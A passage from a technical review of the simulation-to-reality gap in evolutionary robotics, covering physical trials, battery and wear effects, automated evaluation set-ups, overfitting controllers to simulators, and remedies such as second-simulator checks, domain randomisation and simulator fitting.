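after t seconds. If the program misjudges the body's tilt by 0.3 degrees, a little of the pull of gravity looks like forward acceleration, and b is about 0.05 metres per second squared. The position is then wrong by 2.5 metres after ten seconds and by 360 metres after two minutes. The gaits that Koos and colleagues found with the penalty covered less than a metre on average.

Counting wheel turns or steps avoids this drift but assumes that the wheels or feet do not slip, and slipping is one of the things the trial is supposed to reveal. The program could instead ignore position and compare raw sensor readings with simulated ones, but Bongard and Lipson found that such signals soon diverge even when the simulator is nearly right.

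Visual odometry is a better substitute. A program picks out distinctive points in a camera image, finds them again in the next image, and calculates the camera movement that would account for the shift. A depth camera also measures how far away the points are, which gives the movement in centimetres. Over a few metres, the errors usually build up much more slowly than an accelerometer's. The hexapod in the T-Resilience tests measured its distance this way.

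Visual odometry works poorly when a jolt blurs the image or the camera faces a blank wall. If it fails mainly for jolting gaits, the surrogate model will steer the search away from them, even when the simulator predicts their performance accurately.

### Batteries, wear and damage

A robot can also change between trials. Nygaard and colleagues powered their robot by cable and lowered the supply from 14.8 to 12 volts, a drop that a draining battery can cause. They ran five evolved gaits ten times at each voltage.

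| Mean speed at 14.8 V (m/min) | Mean speed at 12 V (m/min) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.64 | −2% |
| 2.80 | 2.62 | −6% |
| 5.54 | 4.54 | −18% |
| 7.15 | 4.60 | −36% |
| 8.96 | 5.59 | −38% |

Suppose a simulator predicted all five gaits perfectly at the higher voltage. In a ten-second trial at the lower voltage, the fastest gait would cover 93 cm instead of 149, a disparity of 56 cm, while the slowest would be off by a few millimetres. A surrogate model fitted to these trials would predict that fast gaits transfer badly, although the simulator was wrong only about the battery's voltage. The experimenter can power the robot through a cable, recharge it often, or occasionally repeat a known gait to check for changes. Repeating a gait uses some of the few trials available.

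Wear has a similar effect but is harder to reverse. Nygaard, Howard and Glette (2020), in *Real World Morphological Evolution is Feasible*, warn that longer experiments bring a higher chance of sudden damage, as well as gradual wear that affects the results. Their own runs were short, with six taking about an hour each and ten in a later experiment taking just under two hours each. Damage to larger robots can limit how much data experimenters collect, as it did for Gao and colleagues.

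One way to protect the robot is to forbid dangerous controllers. The allowed ranges for step length and step frequency on the four-legged robot would have permitted a nominal speed of 36 metres per minute, but Nygaard and colleagues limited it to 10 because the robot might have damaged itself. A simulated search needs a similar limit before it sends a controller to a robot, because nothing breaks in simulation. The limit matters especially when the program chooses the most unusual controller for the next trial, because an unusual controller may also move the robot violently.

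### Choices that the experimenter makes by hand

The transferability approach leaves three further decisions to the experimenter. First, the experimenter chooses which behavioural features to use before any trial has shown what the simulator gets wrong.

The second is the disparity threshold. It should at least exceed the variation between repeated runs of one gait, or chance will decide which gaits count as transferable. At full voltage, the speed of the fastest gait in the table had a standard deviation of 0.13 metres per minute, or about 2 cm in ten seconds. The 10 cm threshold in T-Resilience would be well above that, but it might not exceed the measured variation if the position came from a camera with an error of 10 cm.

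The third choice is the diversity threshold, which is how much a controller must differ from those already tried to qualify for a trial. Koos and colleagues tuned it by hand to get the number of trials they wanted. This takes some care because the maximum number of trials depends strongly on both the threshold and the number of features used to compare controllers. Suppose that three features, each scaled from 0 to 1, describe a gait, and that the distance between two gaits is the largest difference in any one feature. With a threshold of 0.3, the robot can try at most 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 gaits before every other gait is too close to one of them. Halving the threshold raises this limit to 7 × 7 × 7 = 343. With ten features, even a threshold of 0.3 allows up to 4¹⁰, or about a million, so it hardly limits the number of trials.

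A real search covers only part of the range, so it will use fewer trials than these limits, but the experimenter cannot easily predict how many. Rehearsing the search with a second simulator in place of the robot would give an estimate.

### Whether longer searches need more trials

Silva and colleagues (2016) argue in *Open Issues in Evolutionary Robotics* that the transferability approach may become unfeasible when a task needs hundreds or thousands of generations. They add that evaluating controllers automatically on hardware is difficult.

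How much the first point matters depends on how the experimenter schedules the trials. The table gives the time on the robot, assuming each trial takes one minute including the reset.

| Generations | One trial every generation | One trial every 20 generations | 25 trials in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3 h 20 min | 10 min | 25 min |
| 1,000 | 16 h 40 min | 50 min | 25 min |
| 10,000 | about 7 days | 8 h 20 min | 25 min |

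The number of physical trials need not grow with the number of generations. T-Resilience ran for 1,000 generations with 25 trials, and TBR-Evolution ran for 3,000 with 60. The method allows at most one trial per generation, but running that many would be impractical in a long search. If the robot needed help every one to five minutes, as the four-legged robot did, 10,000 one-minute trials would require between 2,000 and 10,000 interventions.

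Limiting the number of trials makes the surrogate model less reliable because the search moves further between them. In T-Resilience, trials are 40 generations apart, so a search that moves through the feature range by 0.001 per generation would move by 0.04 between trials. If the same 25 trials were spread over 10,000 generations, they would be 400 generations apart and the search would move by 0.4. The search would also have more generations between trials in which to find controllers whose disparity the surrogate underestimates.

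Harder tasks also tend to need more features to describe the behaviour. If 25 trials are spread evenly over the range of gaits described by three features, each trial has to represent gaits that differ by up to 34% of the full range in every feature. With ten features, this rises to 72%.

The objection about cost therefore becomes one about the simulator's accuracy. It is weaker if the simulator has a simple error that a few trials can reveal, however long the search runs. If the error differs for each kind of behaviour, a fixed number of trials covers a smaller share of the behaviours the longer the search runs.

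### Swarms

With a swarm, one robot in trouble can spoil the trial for all the others. If each robot has a 2 per cent chance of getting stuck or losing power during a trial, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

for n robots. This is 18 per cent for ten robots and 64 per cent for 50. Someone also has to return every robot to its starting position, charge all the batteries, and make sure that the tracking system does not confuse two identical robots when they pass close together.

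Disparity between simulation and reality is also harder to define for a swarm. If two robots just miss each other in simulation but collide in reality, all their later movements may differ, even though the swarm does the same job. Group measures, such as the amount of food collected or the average distance between robots, are less sensitive to such accidents. O'Dowd and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing only scores from real trials, so they did not need to record paths or match starting positions.

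### Robots whose bodies evolve

When evolution changes the body as well as the controller, the reality gap can differ between robots. On slightly uneven tiles, for example, wheels may catch on an edge that a leg would step over. If the simulator treats the floor as flat, its error is large for the wheeled robot and small for the legged one. Trials of one body may therefore be a poor guide to the simulator's error for another. The same behavioural feature can also mean different things in different robots, as when a body close to the ground is normal for a robot on wheels but may be a sign that one on legs is falling.

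The robot built by Nygaard and colleagues can change its body easily, because motors in its legs change the length of each segment by about a millimetre per second. Its possible bodies differ only in the lengths of the upper and lower leg. According to Nygaard and colleagues, most other work on evolving real bodies has required excessive time or human help, or has used very simple robots.

When each robot's body has to be built, construction may take longer than the trials. If an automated workshop builds ten robots a week, an experiment that needs 100 robots requires ten weeks of construction. Running ten one-minute trials on every robot adds less than 17 hours in total, so each robot could have many more trials without much delay.

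The experimenter could also use those extra trials to improve the controller on the robot. A body that does badly with its simulated controller may do well after a little learning. If the experimenter rejects bodies for high disparity before this learning, the search loses bodies that would have done well after it.

### What automated set-ups achieve

The most reliable automated trials so far use robot arms. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) tests finished controllers on tasks such as opening a drawer, moving a plastic eggplant and folding a cloth. After each trial, a vision-language model, a neural network that answers questions about images, classifies the result as a success or failure from a camera picture. A second controller then resets the scene. Zhou and colleagues trained the vision-language model on about 1,000 images and the reset controller on about 100 demonstrations.

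Another network checks the reset and repeats it if necessary. The program also keeps the arm inside a safe area, restarts motors that fail in a collision, and messages a person if its own attempts fail.

In a 24-hour test on the drawer tasks, the system ran about 850 trials and needed help three times. Zhou and colleagues estimate that it saves more than 99 per cent of the human time, with three minutes of help replacing about 16 hours of manual work. This estimate excludes the time the robot spends waiting for help. They assume that a person responds within 30 minutes by day and eight hours at night, which would leave the robot idle for about five hours in every 24. In another test, the motors overheated after about eight hours and the scores began to drift, so the researchers now pause the arm for 20 minutes every six hours.

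AutoEval's resets work less well when a task has several steps, because failures at different steps leave the scene in different states. *From Rollout to Reset* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides the reset into short skills, such as closing the drawer or putting the lemon back on its plate. Depth cameras locate the objects, and a language model chooses which skills to use and in what order. The paper's system, HALTER, restored the scene in 76 of 100 trials, compared with 52 for a version of AutoEval on the same tasks. Automation saved labour but used more robot time, with HALTER taking 121 seconds per trial and AutoEval 104, compared with 53 for a person.

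*Practice Is Not Free* (2026) reports early, small-scale results for a robot that practises without a person resetting it after each attempt. The robot spent about a quarter of its time returning to its home position and waiting for the detector. A rule that made it ask for help after two failures in a row did not save human time, which rose from 2.3 to 10.4 seconds per success. But the comparison covered only three sessions without the rule and two with it, and the rule did not cause most of the increase.

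The next table converts the published figures into interventions per hour.

| Set-up | Running time | Interventions | Interventions per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robot, Nygaard and colleagues | Runs of about 1 hour | One every 1–5 minutes | 12–60 |
| AutoEval, drawer tasks, Zhou and colleagues | 24 hours | 3 | 0.1 |
| AutoEval, tasks with several steps, Jiang and colleagues | 2.9 hours | 46 | 16 |
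| HALTER, same tasks, Jiang and colleagues | 3.4 hours | 25 | 7 |
| Practice without the retry rule, *Practice Is Not Free* | 31 minutes | 5 | 10 |

How often automated trials need human help depends far more on the task than on the year of the study. AutoEval needed help more than 100 times as often on the longer tasks as on the drawer task.

Mistakes in automatic scoring affect the penalty more than they affect these systems. In a test of 50 trials with the eggplant, AutoEval failed to reset the scene three times and wrongly recorded a success each time. Three errors in 50 change an average success rate by only a few percentage points. A surrogate model built from ten trials, however, uses each result to predict a whole region of behaviours. At the same error rate, there is a 46 per cent chance that at least one of the ten results is wrong. Repeating each trial would help, but it would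 double the number of trials.

Automation also takes work to set up, which Zhou and colleagues put at one to three hours of human effort for a new task. If a manual reset takes a minute, automation starts to save time after 60 to 180 trials. The experiments with the penalty used between about six and 60 trials per run, so for a single run it was probably quicker to reset the robot by hand. Automation becomes the quicker option for the long searches that Silva and colleagues have in mind, or when many runs share one set-up.

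Automating trials of a walking robot would probably take more than three hours. An arm fixed to a table cannot fall over or move out of place, and its joint sensors show where its hand is. Zhou and colleagues expect trials to be harder to automate for mobile robots that handle objects, because the system would have to reset a whole room, judge success from cameras that cover only part of the room, and keep a moving robot safe.

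## Whether physical trials improve transfer more than other methods

In 2016, Silva and colleagues judged that researchers had not extensively compared the different approaches to the reality gap. Ligot and Birattari made much the same complaint in *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms* (2022). Papers that introduce a method often compare it with older ones, but its inventors usually test both methods themselves and may have to rebuild the older one from incomplete descriptions, as Koos and colleagues did with Jakobi's.

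The same problem affects the hexapod tests that compared the penalty with simulator correction. T-Resilience beat a version of Bongard's self-modelling algorithm in these tests, but T-Resilience's inventors ran both methods, and their version of self-modelling had trouble even with the intact robot. The result is a reason to doubt self-modelling on a robot with 18 motors but weak evidence against correction in general. It is unclear whether an independent group has repeated the comparison.

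Correcting the simulator has broader support than penalising controllers that exploit its errors. SimOpt, SPI-Active and ASAP used different robots and algorithms, and all reported better transfer after fitting a simulator to real data. At least one of the penalty's three inventors co-authored each of its later tests, on the hexapod and on the humanoid DARwIn-OP, so those tests extend the original work but do not replicate it independently.

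### Nine neural-network methods on a swarm

The most systematic comparison on real robots concerns methods that use no physical trials during the search. Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design*, tested nine ways of evolving neural networks for a swarm of 20 e-pucks. There were five missions:

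- gathering on one of two black areas
- gathering on a single black area
- carrying virtual items from food sources to a nest
- entering a shelter with walls on three sides
- passing through a gate in one direction

Each method ran ten times on each mission and was allowed 200,000 simulated runs each time. This produced 450 neural networks, which the experimenters tested on the real swarm without changes. All nine methods already used the standard precautions of adding noise to the simulator and varying the starting conditions.

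The experimenters also tested two baselines. In RandomWalk, the robots drive straight until they meet an obstacle, turn for a random time and drive on. Chocolate is a search method that assembles a controller from six ready-made behaviours, such as moving towards a light, and six conditions for switching between them, such as a black floor. Each controller can use at most four behaviours.

In simulation, the neural networks did about as well as Chocolate and sometimes better. On the real robots, the networks from all nine methods did significantly worse than Chocolate and only marginally better than RandomWalk. The choice of evolutionary algorithm made no practical difference. The more sophisticated algorithms did not improve on EvoStick, the simplest, which adjusts only the 50 connection strengths between 25 inputs and two outputs.

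Hasselmann and colleagues blame overfitting, which in machine learning means fitting the peculiarities of the training data and then doing badly on new data. Here, the simulator serves as the training data. Chocolate's ready-made behaviours give the search fewer ways to exploit the simulator's errors, which would explain why its controllers transferred better. If so, limiting what a controller can do may improve transfer without any physical trials.

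RandomWalk performed about the same in simulation and in reality, which Hasselmann and colleagues take as a sign that the simulator is reasonably accurate. But RandomWalk steers away from obstacles and never makes the robots gather, so it hardly tests the simulator in the situations where the other controllers failed. Robots running those controllers tended to get stuck in clusters against the walls, probably because the simulator let robots slide past the walls and each other too easily. Real e-pucks also differ slightly in their sensors and motors, while the simulated ones were identical. Missing physics therefore contributed to the failures, and a search can overfit a simulator only if the simulator has errors.

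Chocolate differs from the neural networks both in flexibility and in having behaviours that an expert wrote by hand. These behaviours may work on an e-puck because of what the expert knew about the robot. A method called Arlequin could help to separate this explanation from the one based on flexibility, since it assembles behaviours that EvoStick has evolved. Ligot and Birattari include Arlequin in their 2022 study but group its results with those of Chocolate and similar methods.

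### A reality gap between two simulators

If overfitting causes the loss of performance, the loss should also appear when a controller moves from one simulator to another. Ligot and Birattari tested this in *Simulation-only experiments to mimic the effects of the reality gap*, using the foraging mission and the mission with two black areas. Their simulators, A and B, differed only in noise. B had three times as much noise on the wheels and 18 times as much on the light sensors, and its robots were slightly more likely to fail to locate a neighbour.

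Controllers that EvoStick had evolved for foraging in A did significantly worse in B. The researchers conclude that performance can drop even when the second setting is no more complex than the first. But foraging was probably harder in B. Robots can navigate by a lamp behind the nest, and their light readings range from 0 to 1, so B's error of up to 0.9 hides most of the signal.

A harder simulator does not by itself explain why the order of the methods changed. In earlier experiments with e-pucks, EvoStick beat Vanilla, a predecessor of Chocolate, in simulation but lost to it on the real robots. Ligot and Birattari call this a rank inversion in *On Mimicking the Effects of the Reality Gap with Simulation-Only Experiments* (2018). The same reversal appeared between A and B. But they tried different noise levels until they found a B that produced it, so the experiment shows that noise alone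 can cause a reversal, not that it usually does.

In a second experiment, they removed the trial and error by drawing the noise levels at random, and performance dropped again. But most of the random simulators were also harsher than A. The range for light-sensor noise was 0 to 1.5, and A's value was 0.05, so about 97 per cent of the draws had noisier light sensors.

### Predicting real scores and evolving better controllers

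The 2022 study asked whether simulator B could predict how well controllers would do on real robots. Ligot and Birattari collected 1,021 controllers from seven earlier studies, covering 18 design methods and 45 missions. The searches had all used simulator A, and the real scores came from e-puck swarms. For each controller, the error of a prediction was

error = [(predicted score − real score) / real score]²

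The median squared relative error was 1.0 for A and 0.26 for B, so A was typically wrong by 100 per cent of the real score and B by about 51 per cent. For neural networks alone, A's median was almost 26, or about five times the real score once the square root is taken. For controllers built from ready-made behaviours, the median was 0.1 for A and 0.09 for B.

Ligot and Birattari examined whether this made B the better simulator for evolving controllers. They ran EvoStick and Chocolate in both simulators, ten times for each of two missions, and tested the resulting 80 controllers on 20 e-pucks. The table shows the average drop from the simulated to the real score, as a percentage of the simulated score.

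| Method | Simulator used for the search | Average drop | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate | A | 29% | 20–38% |
| Chocolate | B | 25% | 13–37% |
| EvoStick | A | 81% | 74–88% |
| EvoStick | B | 86% | 80–92% |

Using B made no clear difference to the drop, and the controllers' real scores were no better. B had predicted the performance of controllers evolved in A well, but those controllers could not have adapted to B's errors. When EvoStick searched in B, it overfitted B instead of A. This is strong evidence for the overfitting diagnosis, because the robots, missions and search methods stayed the same and only the simulator changed.

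### What overfitting predicts for the two remedies

A short calculation with invented numbers shows how overfitting depends on the controller and the simulator. Suppose that the real quality of the candidates has a standard deviation of r points, and that the simulator's error has a standard deviation of s points and is unrelated to real quality. If both follow a normal distribution, the candidate with the highest simulated score is on average

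z × √(r² + s²)

points above the average candidate in simulation, but only

z × r² / √(r² + s²)

points above it in reality. The number z depends on how many candidates the search has tried. It is about 4 for 20,000 candidates, roughly what EvoStick could score with 200,000 runs and ten runs per score.

| | r | s | Simulated advantage | Real advantage | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible controller | 10 | 30 | 126 | 13 | 90% |
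| Flexible controller, corrected simulator | 10 | 15 | 72 | 22 | 69% |
| Restricted controller | 5 | 5 | 28 | 14 | 50% |

Restricting the controller gives the smallest drop and a slightly better real result than the flexible controller in the original simulator. Correcting the simulator gives the best real result, although the drop is still large. The order could change with other numbers, but the example shows why the size of the drop is a poor measure of success. Aljalbout and colleagues define the performance gap as the absolute difference between a controller's expected scores in simulation and in reality. RandomWalk does very well by that measure because it performs about equally poorly in both.

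If the diagnosis is right, correcting a simulator once will help less than hoped if large errors remain for the next search to exploit. The experiment with simulator B seems to confirm this, but B was a limited kind of correction. Ligot and Birattari changed only the noise, so B's simulated robots presumably still slid too easily along the walls. The researchers also did not revise B after the new controllers had failed. The estimation-exploration algorithm and SimOpt run the new controllers on the robot and correct the simulator again, so each round can remove errors that the last search exploited.

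Hasselmann and colleagues object that correcting a simulator from the failures of particular controllers may lead to ad hoc changes that do not carry over to other methods or missions. This is a serious drawback for a laboratory that wants one simulator for all its swarm missions, but it matters less to someone who only needs a good gait for one robot. *Recent trends in robot learning and evolution for swarm robotics* adds that a highly accurate simulation of thousands of robots would need more computing power than anyone can reasonably provide.

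The penalty uses physical trials much as machine learning uses validation data, which is kept out of training to detect overfitting. A controller that relies on the simulator's errors behaves differently on the robot, and the penalty then steers the search away from similar controllers. But a search that uses the same few results for hundreds of generations can overfit them too, by finding controllers whose disparity the surrogate model underestimates. TBR-Evolution's occasional very large errors may be an example. This risk is a reason to add new trials throughout the search and keep a few back for the final choice.

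Both remedies should also help less when a controller is already hard to overfit. A swarm designed with EvoStick lost more than 80 per cent of its simulated score, so a physical trial could reveal a lot, while one designed with Chocolate lost between a quarter and a third. Hasselmann and colleagues mention the transferability approach as a possible starting point for swarms, but note that it requires robot runs during the search, whereas they were studying design done entirely in simulation. They prefer regularisation, which means discouraging overfitting, for example by restricting the controller or stopping the search early.

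However, restricting the controller does not always work. The four-legged robot's gait had only two adjustable numbers, far fewer than EvoStick's 50, yet evolution in simulation alone still reached a false peak, and the resulting gaits travelled about two thirds less far on the robot than in simulation. Success seems to depend on whether the remaining options include behaviour that the simulator gets badly wrong, which the designer may not know without physical trials.

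### Checking controllers in a second simulator

Simulator B predicted real scores well as long as the search had not used it, so evolving controllers in one simulator and testing the winners in another before trying them on the robot may be an easy precaution. In *Bridging the Reality Gap*, Eaton (2016) took this precaution with kicks for the humanoid Nao, evolving them in V-REP and checking them in Webots, which had a different physics engine and a slightly different model of the robot.

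A kick consisted of four body postures, each with positions for 24 joints, and the time allowed for each movement. Its fitness was

f = 100 × t × (1 + d)

where t is the time the robot stayed upright, up to five seconds, and d is the distance the ball travelled forward. A robot that kicked hard and fell at once therefore scored poorly. Eaton picked ten successful kicks at random from one run and tried all of them in Webots and on the real Nao, including those that Webots would have ruled out.

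| Result in Webots | Kicks | Stable kicks on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | 5 | 4 |
| Fell once or was clearly unsteady | 3 | 0 |
| Repeatedly unstable | 2 | 0 |

One of the three unsteady kicks struck the ball effectively on the real Nao, but the robot wobbled badly afterwards. Four of all ten kicks were stable, compared with four of the five that passed the Webots check. If the Webots result were unrelated to the real one, the chance that all four stable kicks would be among those five is about 2 per cent.

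Eaton calls this test preliminary. The ten kicks came from a single run and may have been similar, and he ran the real robot more slowly than the simulated one, which made transfer more likely. A second simulator also cannot reveal an error it shares with the first, and Eaton suspected that both had the wrong friction for the real floor. Still, running only the kicks that were stable in Webots would have avoided four that made the Nao fall, with almost no downside. Physical trials cannot give this warning without risking a fall.

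In a larger study, a second simulator, B, was more useful for ruling out bad types of controller than for finding the best individual one. When Ligot and Birattari compared a neural network with a controller of another type, such as one built from ready-made behaviours, B's scores correctly predicted which would do better on the robots 67 per cent of the time, against 51 per cent for simulator A. For two controllers of the same type, B's predictions were right only 46 per cent of the time. The experimenters had run most controllers only once on the robots, so some of these errors are due to chance variation in the robot scores.

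The median error fell from 0.41 with one randomly chosen simulator to about 0.30 with the median score from 50, but using more than ten brought no significant improvement. Ligot and Birattari suggest that such predictions could replace some of the robot trials in the transferability approach. The search would then favour controllers that do well in the second simulator, and the experiment with B suggests that it would start to overfit that simulator too. Eaton's arrangement seems safer because the second simulator plays no part in the search.

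### Domain randomisation and simulators fitted to data

Domain randomisation instead trains the controller across many simulators. *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) notes that the results can depend heavily on which parameters vary and by how much, and that heavy randomisation may do worse than a milder version. Sobanbabu and colleagues likewise warn that very broad ranges produce cautious controllers that underperform on the real robot. A controller trained to cope with slippery surfaces will also walk carefully on surfaces with good grip.

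In *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, Rizvi and Tomar (2026) directly compared randomisation with measurement. The task was to control a pendulum with two unknown physical parameters, and a second simulation stood in for the real pendulum. They varied the number of trials used to estimate the parameters and the width of the randomisation during training.

A few trials closed most of the gap. With any trial data, the best controllers were those trained only at the estimated values of the simulator parameters, not over a wider range around them. Randomising over a broad range did not make up for a lack of measurements, even when the range contained the true values.

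This supports physical trials, but the conditions were easy. With only two unknowns and no missing physics, a few recordings can estimate both almost correctly, and any extra randomisation trains the controller on pendulums it will never have to control. Rizvi and Tomar say that randomisation may be more useful when the simulator has the wrong structure. They recommend measuring whatever can be measured and randomising only what remains uncertain.

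*AdaDexTrack* (2026) follows this division of labour on a real robot arm and hand. Its developers moved each joint back and forth, recorded the response, and adjusted that joint's stiffness and damping in the simulator until the simulated movement matched the real one. They then randomised the dynamics during training, with wider ranges for the mass, friction and bounciness of the objects the hand would hold. This makes sense because the arm stays the same from one task to the next while the objects change. But this is an example of current practice, not a test of whether combining the two methods works better than using either alone.

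Fitting a simulator can also raise the score of a good controller that works on the real robot but does badly in simulation. *Achieving Precise and Reliable Locomotion with Differentiable Simulation-Based System Identification* (2025) describes a real robot that walked successfully, while its simulated copy gradually fell over with the default motor parameters. With fitted parameters, the simulated robot walked much like the real one. A search in the original simulator would have discarded this gait, and a disparity penalty would have lowered its score because the real and simulated robots moved differently.

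As with SPI-Active, the choice of recorded movements affects how much fitting helps. *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification* (2026) describes how to design movements that separate the effects of different parameters. The method improved parameter estimates and the transfer of controllers from one simulation to another for the four-legged Go2, the humanoid G1 and a small drone, the Crazyflie. On a real humanoid, the Booster K1, the reported gain is a closer match between simulated and real movement. That may not produce better controllers, since the most accurate replay in the ASAP tests did not produce the best ones.

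Most of these recent methods collect their data before training begins, so the evidence that real data improve transfer is stronger than the evidence for spreading physical trials through the search. Collecting data beforehand is also often easier, because the experimenter can record everything in one session. Trials during the search are most likely to be worth the extra trouble when the search reaches behaviour that the first recordings did not cover, as happened when the Nao's gait changed so much that Farchy and colleagues had to refit their joint model.
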